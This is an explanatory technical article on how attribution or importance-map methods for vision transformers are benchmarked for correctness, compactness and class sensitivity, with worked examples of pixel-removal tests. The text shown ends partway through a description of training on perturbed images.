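# Benchmarks for importance estimators: correctness, compactness and class sensitivity

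## What importance estimators are and which three properties are scored

An importance estimator scores how much each part of an input mattered to a neural network's output. Many papers call it an attribution method or a saliency method. When the network classifies images, the parts are pixels or small squares of pixels, and the scores for one image can be shown as a picture called an importance map. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network that predicts a disease from a scan, where a map could show the doctor which part of the scan led to the prediction. Developers can also use these maps to look for faults in a model.

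Different importance estimators often produce different maps for the same image and network, so anyone who wants to rely on a map needs a way to tell good estimators from bad ones. Brocki, Binda and Chung (2024), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, scored ten estimators on three properties. Correctness is how well the importance scores match what the model uses. Compactness is how much the scores concentrate on few inputs. Class sensitivity is how much the map depends on the class one asks about.

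### One photograph with two objects

A photograph might show both a golden retriever and a tench, a freshwater fish. Both are among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs for training and testing image classifiers. An ImageNet classifier gives the photograph a raw score for each class, called a logit. A higher logit means stronger support for that class. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

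When a picture contains two objects, it matters whether one measures logits or probabilities. Suppose the retriever's logit is 9, the tench's is 8, and the other 998 are too low to matter. The softmax gives the retriever 73% and the tench 27%. If blurring the tench lowers its logit to 2, the retriever's probability rises to 99.9%, although its logit has not changed. Someone who measured probabilities would conclude that the tench had been evidence against the retriever. Brocki and colleagues avoid this confusion by measuring logits.

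The target class is the class whose logit a map is supposed to explain. With tench as the target, one would expect high scores on the fish. The dog's pixels might score near zero, or below zero if they are counter-evidence, meaning input that lowers the target's logit. Only signed scores can record counter-evidence, because they can be negative, whereas the lowest score an unsigned map can give the dog is zero.

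### Why a map has no answer key

We can check a classifier's prediction against the test image's label, but nobody can supply a correct importance map to check an estimator against. A person could draw a box around the object and measure how much of the importance falls inside, but this would penalise a correct map if the classifier relied on something outside the box. For example, if a classifier recognises a tench, a kind of fish, partly by the hands of the angler holding it, a correct map highlights the hands too. Sundararajan and colleagues make this objection with a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, where their own method also highlighted the leaf under the insect, which may well have contributed to the prediction.

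The difficulty remains even when the function is simple. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two inputs, and the first input rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3. The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, attributes the whole rise to the first input because that input is the smaller one throughout. Another method, from the theory of cost sharing, changes the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results, which gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. Part of the difficulty, then, is that "contribution" has more than one reasonable meaning, and inspecting the network would not settle which one to use.

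The natural way to test an estimator is to remove the pixels it ranks highest and see whether the model's output drops. Sundararajan and colleagues found that no such test they could think of separated the effects of a bad estimator, a badly behaved model, and the unnatural image left after the removal. They turned instead to axioms, which are properties that a method can be proved to satisfy.

Researchers can get around the lack of a known correct answer by designing data that has one. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a review of how researchers test explanations, describes an artificial set of flower pictures in which only colour distinguishes the classes. A model that classifies these almost perfectly has presumably learned to use the coloured area, so researchers can compare the importance map with that area. They can't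 make this comparison for a model trained on ordinary photographs.

### What a vision transformer computes

The ten estimators in the 2024 comparison all explain a vision transformer, the kind of network that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues brought to large-scale image classification in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The model cuts the image into a grid of square patches. It flattens the pixel values of each patch into a list and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get one vector per patch, called a token. It then adds a learned position vector to each token. The model also puts an extra token, called the class token, at the front of the sequence; this token doesn't represent any patch. A 224 × 224 pixel image with 8 × 8 pixel patches gives 28 × 28 = 784 patch tokens, or 785 tokens with the class token.

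The tokens then pass through a stack of blocks, and in each block self-attention moves information between them. The model computes a query, key and value vector for each token. To update the class token, it takes the dot product of the class token's query with each token's key, scales the results and applies a softmax, which gives each token a positive weight such that the weights sum to one. It then adds the weighted sum of the value vectors to the class token. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own matrices, and a small network then processes each token.

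After the last block, a classification head computes the logits. In this set-up, the head is a single linear layer that reads only the class token, so anything the fish contributes to the tench logit must have reached that token through attention.

### The ten estimators

The attention map, the simplest of the ten, shows the weights that the class token gives to each patch in the last block, averaged over the attention heads. The computation stops before the classification head, so the map is the same for every target class.

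Most of the others start from a gradient, the rate at which the target logit changes as an input value changes. Input × Gradient multiplies that rate by the input value, as one would multiply a coefficient by a feature in a linear model. This method can miss an input's contribution where the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x receives no credit even though it alone produced the output.

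Integrated Gradients repairs this with a baseline x′, usually a black image. It collects the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual image x:

score of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the output to explain. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Its average is ½, and multiplying this by the input's change of 2 gives the output's full rise of 1. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline. SmoothGrad addresses noise by adding small random disturbances to copies of the image, computing a gradient map for each copy and averaging the maps. Brocki and colleagues use 50 steps for Integrated Gradients and 50 copies for SmoothGrad.

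Grad-CAM was developed for convolutional networks, the older family of image classifiers. It propagates the gradient back only to a late layer and averages it over all positions to get one weight per feature channel. It then uses these weights to sum the channels at each position and sets negative sums to zero. The version for transformers applies this to the output of the last attention layer.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) propagates the class score backward through the network layer by layer, using redistribution rules instead of ordinary gradients. Partial LRP is a variant for the multi-head attention of transformers. The study's "relevance propagation" estimator is a different method. In each block, it multiplies the attention weights by the gradient of the target logit with respect to those weights, keeps the positive products, and accumulates them across blocks.

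The paper introduces the last three estimators itself. Class-discriminative attention maps (CDAM) multiply each token entering the last attention layer by the gradient of the target logit with respect to that token, and sum the products. Smooth CDAM averages the result over 50 noisy versions of the tokens. Integrated CDAM moves from a baseline of zeros to the actual tokens in 50 steps, as Integrated Gradients does with pixels.

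Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients and all three forms of CDAM give signed scores. SmoothGrad does too when it averages raw gradients, but some implementations take absolute values. Attention maps are unsigned because softmax weights cannot be negative, and Grad-CAM and relevance propagation are unsigned because they discard negative values. Partial LRP's rules can produce negative relevance, but whether any of it reaches the map depends on the implementation.

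### Where the three criteria come from

For a long time, researchers commonly argued for a new estimator by showing a few maps that looked right. Nauta and colleagues searched the 2014–2020 proceedings of twelve leading conferences and found 312 papers that introduced a method for explaining machine-learning models. Of these, 33% offered only such anecdotal evidence, 58% included some quantitative evaluation, and 22% included a study with human users.

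A map that looks right is weak evidence that the estimator works, because the map's appearance depends on both the estimator and the model. If the map for "tench" highlights the anglers' hands, the estimator may be broken, or it may be correctly showing that the model relies on hands. We can't tell which from the map alone. A map can also look right when the estimator is wrong. The review cites work by Adebayo and colleagues in which saliency maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without using the classifier. Such a filter would outline the fish, which looks like a sensible explanation of "tench".

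Nauta and colleagues therefore split the quality of an explanation into twelve properties, which they call the Co-12. Correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and covariate complexity concern the explanation's content. Compactness, composition and confidence concern its presentation, and context, coherence and controllability concern the user. They place plausibility under coherence and insist on scoring it separately from correctness.

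Brocki and colleagues take three properties from this list. In the review, correctness means faithfulness to the model, however good or bad the model is. Contrastivity is how well an explanation discriminates between targets, which for a classifier is class sensitivity. Compactness concerns an explanation's size and is desirable because human readers have limited capacity. It differs in kind from the other two, since a map can be less compact than another without being less true.

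Scoring all three properties at once was unusual. Of the 181 papers in the review that introduced a method and evaluated it quantitatively, 73 measured one of the twelve properties, 56 measured two, and the other 52 measured three or more. Contrastivity had attracted little work. The review's table of evaluation methods lists six papers that checked whether the explanation changes with the target, compared with 31 that tested correctness by removing or adding features step by step.

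The same three ideas had already appeared together in 2019, in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* by Pope, Kolouri and colleagues. The paper studied graph convolutional networks, classifiers whose input is a graph, in this case either a molecule with atoms as nodes or a scene with objects as nodes. Each task had two classes, and each explanation method gave every node a score for each class. The paper defined three measures. Fidelity is the drop in accuracy from masking every node that scores above 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other two measures first convert each class's map of scores to a yes or no per node. Contrastivity is the number of nodes on which the two maps disagree, divided by the number marked yes in at least one map. Sparsity is one minus the share of all nodes marked yes in at least one map.

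In their supplement, Pope and colleagues work through an example with a 29-atom molecule. The maps for the two classes mark 14 atoms in total, none for both, so contrastivity is 14/14 = 1. Sparsity is 1 − 14/29, or about 0.52.

The results of Pope and colleagues suggest that scoring correctness alone can be misleading. A plain gradient method had the highest fidelity on average, with an accuracy loss of 0.40 on the task of telling country scenes from urban ones. But its contrastivity on that task was only 0.02 out of 100, meaning that it marked practically the same objects for "country" as for "urban". Pope and colleagues judged it unsuitable for class-specific explanations. Grad-CAM reached a contrastivity of 99.99 on the same task, with a fidelity of 0.25. Having only two classes probably raises Grad-CAM's contrastivity, since evidence for one class tends to be evidence against the other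 and the method deletes negative sums. The separation may be less clean with 1,000 classes.

The names shift from paper to paper while the questions stay much the same:

| Question | Pope and colleagues | Nauta and colleagues | Brocki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the scores match what the model uses? | Fidelity | Correctness | Correctness |
| Do the scores concentrate on few inputs? | Sparsity | Compactness | Compactness |
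| Does the map change with the class? | Contrastivity | Contrastivity | Class sensitivity, or class discrimination |

Brocki and colleagues use "fidelity" for one of their two measures of correctness, but in the review by Nauta and colleagues it means agreement between a model's outputs and those of an explanation that makes its own predictions, such as a decision tree that imitates a neural network. Nauta and colleagues classify this agreement under completeness and stress that it does not measure correctness, since two systems can give the same answers for different reasons.

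### The model and the images in the 2024 study

Brocki and colleagues ran their benchmarks on ViT-S/8, a small vision transformer with 12 blocks, tokens of 384 numbers and patches of 8 × 8 pixels. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021, *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*) had trained it on ImageNet photographs without labels, using a procedure called DINO. DINO gives two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, different random crops of the same image. It trains the student to match the teacher's output and sets the teacher's weights to a running average of the student's.

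Brocki and colleagues froze this network and trained a linear classification head on top of it with the ImageNet labels, for ten passes through the data. The resulting classifier was right on 77.0% of images. That is respectable but not the best the architecture allows, since Caron and colleagues report 78.3% for a small DINO transformer that simply compares each image with its nearest neighbours in the training set. Because the transformer stayed frozen, the labels shaped only the head, and the attention weights come from a network trained without labels.

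DINO also produces unusually good attention maps. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) compares thresholded attention maps with the true outlines of objects in a standard test set. With 16-pixel patches, a small DINO transformer reached an overlap score of 45.9, compared with 27.3 for one trained with labels. The choice of DINO therefore favours estimators that build on attention, such as CDAM, and Brocki and colleagues write that the quality of the attention maps strongly influences the quality of CDAM. They print example maps for several other transformers, but all the benchmark scores come from the DINO model.

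The images form two sets of 1,000, both from ImageNet's validation data. One is a random sample. The other contains pictures with two objects, selected using a later relabelling by Beyer and colleagues, which lists several objects per picture where the original labels name one. Some pictures have two labels for the same thing, such as "notebook" and "laptop". To remove these, the authors turned the class names into vectors with a language model and dropped pictures whose vectors were too similar. The remaining pictures, like the one of the dog and the fish, show two different classes, so an estimator can produce a map for each. The class-sensitivity benchmark needs such pictures. The compactness benchmark also uses the two-object set, and the correctness benchmark uses both sets.

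Brocki and colleagues write in their abstract that their benchmark results "suggest" that "existing importance estimators may not provide sufficient class-sensitivity", but they do not say there how much would be sufficient. "Existing" refers to the seven estimators they compared with three forms of CDAM, their own method. They built CDAM to be class-sensitive and also designed the class-sensitivity test.

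## Scoring correctness by removing pixels

Brocki and colleagues measure correctness with two tests that blur part of an image and record how the target logit changes. One test blurs pixels in order of their importance scores. The other blurs randomly placed squares and checks how well the scores inside each square predict the change.

### The two removal curves

The ordered test needs an image, a target class and the importance map for that pair. It works like this:

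1. Rank all pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Blur a growing share of the pixels, most important first, and record the target logit at each step until no sharp pixel is left. The plot of the logit against the blurred share is the MIF curve.
3. Go back to the intact image and repeat with the least important pixels first. This gives the LIF curve.
4. Average the MIF curves of all the images, and do the same with the LIF curves.
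5. Take the area between the two average curves, which is the fidelity area:

A = ∫ ( f_LIF(p) − f_MIF(p) ) dp

Here p is the share of pixels blurred and f is the average target logit. Both curves start at the logit of the intact image and end at the logit of the fully blurred one, so the area depends only on the logits in between, which depend on the ranking.

Brocki and colleagues replace the removed pixels with pixels from a copy of the image, blurred with a Gaussian of standard deviation 14 pixels. Each pixel in that copy is a weighted average over a neighbourhood several patches wide, so it keeps the rough colour of the area but loses the detail. They chose this blur to limit artefacts, though a partly blurred photograph is still unlike the training images and can disrupt the model's predictions for that reason alone.

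The MIF curve tests the top of the ranking. If the highest scores mark the pixels that the logit depends on, the curve drops steeply. The LIF curve tests the bottom of the ranking, and it stays high for a long time if the lowest scores mark pixels that the model doesn't need. In the photograph of the dog and the fish, with tench as the target, a correct map should result in the fish being blurred almost at once in the MIF order and staying intact until near the end in the LIF order.

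With signed scores, the LIF curve can rise above its starting value before it falls, because the LIF order begins with the most negative scores, which should mark counter-evidence. If the dog lowers the tench logit, blurring the dog raises it. A map that sets all negative scores to zero can't rank the dog below the grass, so at best its curve would usually start flat.

Brocki and Chung observed this rise in a network that classifies photographs of food (*Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, 2023). The logit rose while they removed pixels with negative scores, then fell. Integrated Gradients had a fidelity area of 67.7 with signed scores and 29.4 with absolute values. Both the rise and the advantage of signed scores appeared only after they trained the network on partly masked pictures.

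### An example with four inputs

Suppose the model is f = 4a + 2b + 0c − 1d and all four inputs are 1, so the output is 5. Removing an input sets it to 0. A correct signed map scores the inputs 4, 2, 0 and −1. A map of absolute values scores them 4, 2, 0 and 1, which ranks d above c.

| Map | Curve | Removal order | Output after each removal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | MIF | a, b, c, d | 1, −1, −1, 0 | −1 |
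| Signed | LIF | d, c, b, a | 6, 6, 4, 0 | 16 |
| Absolute | MIF | a, b, d, c | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Absolute | LIF | c, d, b, a | 5, 6, 4, 0 | 15 |

The summed gap between the LIF and MIF outputs is 17 for the signed map and 15 for the absolute one. The signed LIF curve rises from 5 to 6 at the first step because d was lowering the output. The absolute map's LIF curve reaches 6 one step later because c is removed first, which doesn't change the output. A map that replaces the −1 with 0 ties c and d, so its gap is 17 or 15 depending on how the software breaks the tie.

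For an additive model like this one, the gap is a weighted sum of the true contributions. With n inputs, the input at rank r gets the weight n + 1 − 2r. Here the weights are 3, 1, −1 and −3, and 3×4 + 1×2 − 1×0 − 3×(−1) = 17. Swapping two inputs in the correct ranking reduces the gap by twice the difference in their contributions times the difference in their ranks. Placing a vital pixel near the bottom therefore reduces the gap much more than confusing two pixels of similar importance.

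Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, prove that ranking the inputs of an additive model by their contributions gives the best possible area. They also prove that the expected gap between a random ranking and its reverse is zero for any model, because every order is as likely as its reverse, and reversing the order flips the sign of the gap. A fidelity area of zero therefore means that the ranking did no better than chance.

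The area depends only on the ranking. A map with the scores 3, 2, 1 and −20 would also get 17 in the example, even though it makes d look by far the most influential input and d is actually weaker than a or b. A test has to use the sizes of the scores to catch that kind of error.

### From random pixels to random squares

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed such a test after seeing two removal curves cross for a network recognising a handwritten zero. Occlusion-1 scores each pixel by how much the output falls when that pixel alone is removed. Removing its top-ranked pixels affected the output faster at first than removing those chosen by Integrated Gradients, but after about 20 removals Integrated Gradients was ahead. They concluded that Occlusion-1 better describes the effect of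 pixels in isolation, while Integrated Gradients better describes their combined effect.

Their property, Sensitivity-n, makes the number of removed inputs explicit. An estimator satisfies it for a given n if, for every set S of n inputs, the scores in the set add up to the fall in the output when someone removes the whole set:

Σ_{i in S} score_i = f(x) − f(x without S)

Occlusion-1 satisfies sensitivity-n for n = 1 by construction. Integrated Gradients satisfies it when n is the total number of inputs, because its scores add up to the whole change from the baseline. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the five estimators they studied, including these two, satisfies it for every n unless the model behaves linearly. A map with only one number per input cannot represent how inputs interact.

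Since exact agreement isn't achievable, the benchmark measures how close an estimator gets. For each n from one to about 80% of all inputs, it draws 100 random sets of n inputs and computes the Pearson correlation between the sum of a set's scores and the fall in the output when that set is removed. The correlation is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation. The benchmark averages this correlation over about a thousand examples from each dataset. In the four-input example, the correct scores give a correlation of 1 for sets of one, two or three inputs. The scores 3, 2, 1 and −20 give 0.73.

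When Brocki and colleagues tried Sensitivity-n on their vision transformer, the correlation was below 0.1 for every estimator. They suggest that scattered removal leaves enough neighbouring pixels for the model to recognise what was there. For example, the fish will still look much like a fish if we blur every fifth pixel.

Sampling probably makes this worse. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so nearly all random sets of 10,000 contain about a fifth each of the fish, the dog and the background. The sums of scores therefore hardly differ between sets, and these small differences have to predict equally small changes in the logit.

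Brocki and colleagues blur squares instead, because a square can cover the fish or miss it altogether. For one image and one side length, they place 100 squares at random and record the sum of the scores inside each square and the change in the target logit when they blur it. The image's result for that side length is the Pearson correlation between these two quantities over the 100 squares. They repeat this for a range of side lengths and average over the images. The box sensitivity is the area under the curve of average correlation against side length. It can be far above 1 because it adds up correlations over many sizes, so it is useful only for comparing estimators on the same set of sizes.

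It is useful to remove patches of more than one size. Ancona and colleagues made maps by covering parts of a picture with grey patches, and only the larger patches brought out the main subject. A small square over a fish's tail may not change the model's output if the head is still visible.

The box test depends only on the relative sizes of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the correlation unchanged. So does adding the same constant to every pixel's score, because all squares of one size contain the same number of pixels. An unsigned map could therefore achieve a perfect correlation if it gave counter-evidence the lowest scores and everything else proportionally higher ones. It does worse when it gives strong counter-evidence a score of zero, like the background, or a high score.

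### Results on the two-object set

Brocki and colleagues got these results for the 1,000 pictures with two objects. Lower is better for the MIF area, and higher is better for the other three columns.

| Estimator | MIF area | LIF area | Fidelity area | Box sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth CDAM | 282 | 1,110 | 827 | 12.4 |
| Integrated CDAM | 375 | 1,045 | 669 | 13.0 |
| Relevance propagation | 315 | 957 | 643 | 10.0 |
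| Grad-CAM | 300 | 944 | 643 | 8.6 |
| CDAM | 404 | 1,038 | 632 | 12.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 226 | 802 | 574 | 7.6 |
| Input × Gradient | 273 | 713 | 439 | 3.5 |
| Attention map | 452 | 846 | 393 | 4.8 |
| Partial LRP | 489 | 837 | 348 | 4.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 534 | 529 | −4 | 0.4 |

Some fidelity areas differ from LIF minus MIF by one or two, a negligible amount. The areas appear to use a horizontal axis from 0 to 100 per cent. If so, Smooth CDAM's area of 827 means that the target logit was on average 8.3 higher when blurring started from the bottom of the ranking than when it started from the top.

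Smooth CDAM clearly leads in fidelity. Part of its lead may come from tuning, since Brocki and colleagues chose the noise level for Smooth CDAM and SmoothGrad by their performance on 200 validation images. Relevance propagation, Grad-CAM and plain CDAM score below Integrated CDAM and within 11 points of one another. The table gives no confidence intervals, so it would be unwise to rank these three on such a small difference.

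The box test separates these three more clearly. Plain CDAM scores 12.2, relevance propagation 10.0 and Grad-CAM 8.6. All three forms of CDAM beat the other seven estimators on this test, though plain CDAM ranks fifth in fidelity. On the random set, relevance propagation has the largest fidelity area, so CDAM's lead in fidelity depends on which pictures are used.

The attention map gets a middling result because it does not depend on the target class, so it may highlight both the dog and the fish. If the target is tench, some of the early steps in the MIF order then remove pixels from the dog.

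SmoothGrad's maps are not necessarily noise, even though its result looks like that of a random ranking. Brocki and Chung point out that a gradient alone does not show whether an input raised or lowered the output. If an input has the value −1 and the weight 4, its gradient is +4 but its contribution is −4. A ranking by signed gradients puts inputs the model is sensitive to at both ends and mixes supporting and opposing inputs at each end, so the MIF and LIF curves would look alike. In Brocki and Chung's food network, after training on masked pictures, SmoothGrad multiplied by the input had a fidelity area of 69.4, the largest of the nine variants they tested. If Brocki and colleagues ranked pixels by raw signed gradients in 2024, the missing multiplication could explain much of SmoothGrad's result of −4.

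### Why a good MIF curve is not enough

Integrated Gradients has the best MIF area of all ten estimators, at 226, followed by Input × Gradient at 273. Plain CDAM is seventh. The MIF curve alone isn't enough to recommend Integrated Gradients over every form of CDAM, because Integrated Gradients also has the third-lowest LIF area in the table, at 802. The logit fell considerably while only pixels that the method had ranked low were blurred.

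Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, found a likely cause in two convolutional networks. They used pixel-flipping, an older test that removes pixels from most to least relevant and records the output, which amounts to the MIF curve alone. With Integrated Gradients, the output dropped by far the fastest at first and then levelled off. In one picture of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog, replacing 10% of the pixels removed most of the network's score for the class, yet the dog still looked almost intact. Integrated Gradients had found pixels to which the network was very sensitive, but not the whole pattern that makes up the dog. Samek and colleagues describe the result as an adversarial example, an image with small changes that mislead a network but that a person would barely notice.

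This is why Brocki and colleagues prefer the difference between the curves. An estimator can get a low MIF area by triggering the model's weaknesses, but its LIF curve should then give a worse result. This preference also favors their own estimators, which have the three largest LIF areas, but the dog picture shows that their reasoning is sound.

The LIF curve adds information only because the model is not additive. In an additive model, the output without the top k inputs and the output with only those inputs always add up to the same total. The MIF and LIF areas would then have the same sum for every ranking, so either area would determine the other. In the four-input example the sum is 15 for both maps, but in the 2024 table it ranges from 986 for Input × Gradient to 1,442 for CDAM.

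Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad have the three lowest sums, and they are the only estimators here that score each pixel separately. The others score tokens (as partial LRP usually does for vision transformers), so their maps have the resolution of 8 × 8 patches. This may put the pixel-level maps at a disadvantage in the LIF test. Their rankings scatter the blurred pixels over many patches, so most tokens lose some detail early on, whatever the order. Ranking by token blurs whole patches and leaves the rest untouched. Some of the gap between Integrated Gradients and CDAM could therefore come from the resolution of their maps rather than their correctness. Summing the Integrated Gradients scores within each patch before ranking would test this.

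### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two widely used tests, deletion and insertion. Deletion is the area under the MIF curve, so lower is better. Insertion starts from a blurred image, restores the pixels in order of importance and measures the area under the rising curve, so higher is better. Restoring the top 30% of pixels gives the same image as blurring the bottom 70%. The insertion curve is therefore the LIF curve read from right to left, and with identical settings the fidelity area would equal insertion minus deletion.

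Petsiuk and colleagues record the probability of the class instead of the logit, and they replace pixels differently in the insertion and deletion tests. For insertion they avoid a plain grey canvas, because the classifier may classify an oval group of restored pixels on grey as a balloon. For deletion they avoid blurring, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. The objection to blurring also applies to Brocki and colleagues' MIF curve, at least in its early steps, although their heavy blur leaves the model less detail.

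Deletion favours sharper maps and insertion favours more spread-out ones, according to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which tested one estimator at several resolutions on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The paper argues for deletion because the early steps, which matter most, stay close to the original photograph, whereas insertion begins near an artificial image. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) makes the same argument. Both papers propose a new estimator, and in both the rival method RISE does especially well on insertion. In the 2021 paper, for instance, RISE beats the new estimator by 0.546 to 0.370 on one network.

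Taking the difference avoids having to choose between the two tests, but it is still a choice: it gives them equal weight.

### Predicting the exact change

Neither the fidelity area nor the box test requires the scores to have the right absolute size. Infidelity, a measure from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), does. It changes the input by a random amount I and compares the change in the output that the scores predict with the change that occurs:

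infidelity = average of ( scores · I − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )²

Lower infidelity is better. In the four-input example, suppose a map doubles every correct score, to 8, 4, 0 and −2. It still gets a gap of 17 and a correlation of 1. But if we remove one input at a time, its predictions are off by 4, 2, 0 and −1, which gives an infidelity of 5.25, compared with zero for the correct scores.

This strictness suits some estimators better than others. Integrated Gradients gives scores in the same units as the output, so checking their size is fair. Attention weights sum to one whatever the logit is, so infidelity would penalise them for their scale, which was not intended as a prediction.

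The result also depends on the choice of I. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* shows that many existing estimators can be viewed as optimal for some version of infidelity, each with its own kind of change to the input. An estimator can therefore score best because the test removes inputs in the way that the estimator assumes. For example, no estimator can beat Occlusion-1 at predicting the effect of removing one pixel. None of the ten estimators in the 2024 comparison works by blurring squares, so the box test gives none of them this advantage.

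### The reversed ranking as a reference

A removal score is hard to interpret without knowing what other rankings of the same image's pixels would score. The logit may collapse early because the map is good, or because removing almost any pixels from this image would make it collapse. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, AAAI 2025) addresses this with the Quality Gap Estimate, which is the quality of a map minus the quality of a map that ranks the same inputs in the opposite order. The estimate works with any quality measure that takes a map of scores.

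When the quality measure is the area under a removal curve, this formula gives the fidelity area up to a constant factor, because reversing the ranking turns the MIF order into the LIF order. In the four-input example, it gives 17/4 = 4.25. Other researchers call the same difference the symmetric relevance gain.

Eiras-Franco and colleagues tested how well the gap preserves the order that a single curve gives. They used two small datasets, with 10 and 9 input variables, so that they could score every possible ranking (3,628,800 for 10 variables). On the 10-variable dataset, the gap and the single curve agreed on which of two rankings was better in 85% of pairs. The usual alternative, subtracting the average score of some random rankings, needed more than six random rankings per map to do as well, while the gap needs only the reversed ranking.

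They count this agreement as a success because they want to keep the original measure's results and make them easier to interpret. Brocki and colleagues, by contrast, want the LIF curve because it can overturn a result based on the MIF curve. The agreement would be 100% in an additive model, where one curve determines the other, so the 15% of pairs that changed places did so because of interactions between inputs.

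### Inputs that act together

Three functions show how interactions between inputs affect these tests. Each has three inputs, a, b and c, all equal to 1, and gives 7 with all inputs present and 0 with none. In 3a + 3b + c, every input contributes separately. In 6ab + c, a and b count only if both are present. In 6·max(a, b) + c, either a or b alone contributes the full 6, as when a picture shows two tench and one is enough for the logit.

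If we add the inputs one at a time in every possible order and average their effects, we get the scores 3, 3 and 1 for all three functions. These averages are called Shapley values. With the ranking a, b, c, the curves look like this:

| Function | MIF outputs | LIF outputs | Summed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a + 3b + c | 4, 1, 0 | 6, 3, 0 | 4 |
| 6ab + c | 1, 1, 0 | 6, 0, 0 | 4 |
| 6·max(a, b) + c | 7, 1, 0 | 6, 6, 0 | 4 |

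The gap is 4 every time, so a researcher can't tell from the map or its fidelity area whether a and b work separately, jointly or as substitutes. The individual curves differ, however, so plotting them can give information that the area doesn't.

A worse problem is that either curve alone can score a wrong ranking above the correct one. Suppose a map wrongly places c above b, giving the ranking a, c, b. For 6ab + c, the MIF outputs become 1, 0, 0, which is a better result than the correct ranking gets, because once a is gone, removing b has no effect while removing c lowers the output. For 6·max(a, b) + c, the LIF outputs become 7, 6, 0, which again beats the correct ranking. In both cases the gap falls from 4 to 0, so it detects the mistake. The gap does not solve the problem for every interaction, though. Hama and colleagues show that ranking by Shapley values does not always give the best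 area, although it does for models such as logistic regression, where the output always rises with a sum of separate contributions.

Similar conflicts arise among tests for text classifiers. Comprehensiveness is the fall in a class's probability when one deletes the words an explanation selects, which corresponds to one point on the MIF curve. Sufficiency is the fall when one keeps only those words, which corresponds to a point on the LIF curve. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that more careful measurement would not settle this, because "accurately represents the model's behaviour" does not specify which behaviour. The LIF curve is useful for finding which pixels are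 enough for the model to predict "tench", and the MIF curve for finding which pixels to hide so that it no longer does.

The box test can fail completely when inputs can substitute for each other. For 6·max(a, b) + c, removing a or b alone changes nothing, while removing c lowers the output by 1. The scores were 3, 3 and 1, so their correlation with these changes is −1, the worst possible value, even though the map has the best possible fidelity area. In a photograph with a tench at each end, no small square covers both fish, so a map that credits both will look wrong until the squares are large enough to cover them together.

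## When the removal itself confuses the model

A removal test treats a fall in the logit as a sign that the model has lost evidence. But the logit can also fall just because a photograph with a third of its pixels blurred or blacked out is unlike anything in the training set. An estimator could then score well because its ranking produces the images that disrupt the model most, and not because it finds the pixels the model uses. The out-of-distribution objection is that the test images come from a different distribution than the training images, so training does not guarantee how the model behaves on them.

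### Random pixels that beat Grad-CAM

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, show the problem in pixel-flipping tests of VGG-16, a convolutional network, on ImageNet's validation images. They replaced pixels with zeros or random noise. They also removed pixels in random order, which should lower the class score most slowly. At first, however, random removal lowered the score faster than removal by Grad-CAM's ranking. The effect faded as they removed more pixels.

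Wang and Wang tested six estimators, and the plain gradient and two related methods did best. These three spread their high scores over isolated pixels, as a random ranking does, whereas Grad-CAM and the other two mark connected regions. Wang and Wang suspected that removing isolated pixels disturbs the network more than removing a single large region.

To test this, they took the 15,000 to 30,000 pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, out of about 50,000, and removed a growing number of them in random order. This hides the same region as Grad-CAM's order, but in speckles. The score fell faster than with either Grad-CAM's order or random removal over the whole picture. The difference from Grad-CAM's order was largest when about half the region's pixels were gone. At that point Grad-CAM's order had removed the more important half, so loss of evidence can't explain why the speckled version scored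 lower.

In the 2024 comparison, Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient had the best MIF areas, and both rank single pixels. Blurring disrupts the image less than setting pixels to zero, but a blurred pixel between sharp ones still makes a speckle wherever the photograph has fine texture. These speckles may cause some of the early fall in the two methods' MIF curves.

### Training the model on damaged pictures

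One remedy is to make damaged pictures familiar. Brocki and Chung call theirs feature perturbation augmentation. During training on ImageNet and on Food101, a set of food photographs, it works as follows:

1. Select each mini-batch, a small group of images that the network processes together, with probability 0.5.
2. For a selected mini-batch, draw a removal rate between 0 and 0.3 at random.
3. Set each pixel to zero with a probability equal to that rate.
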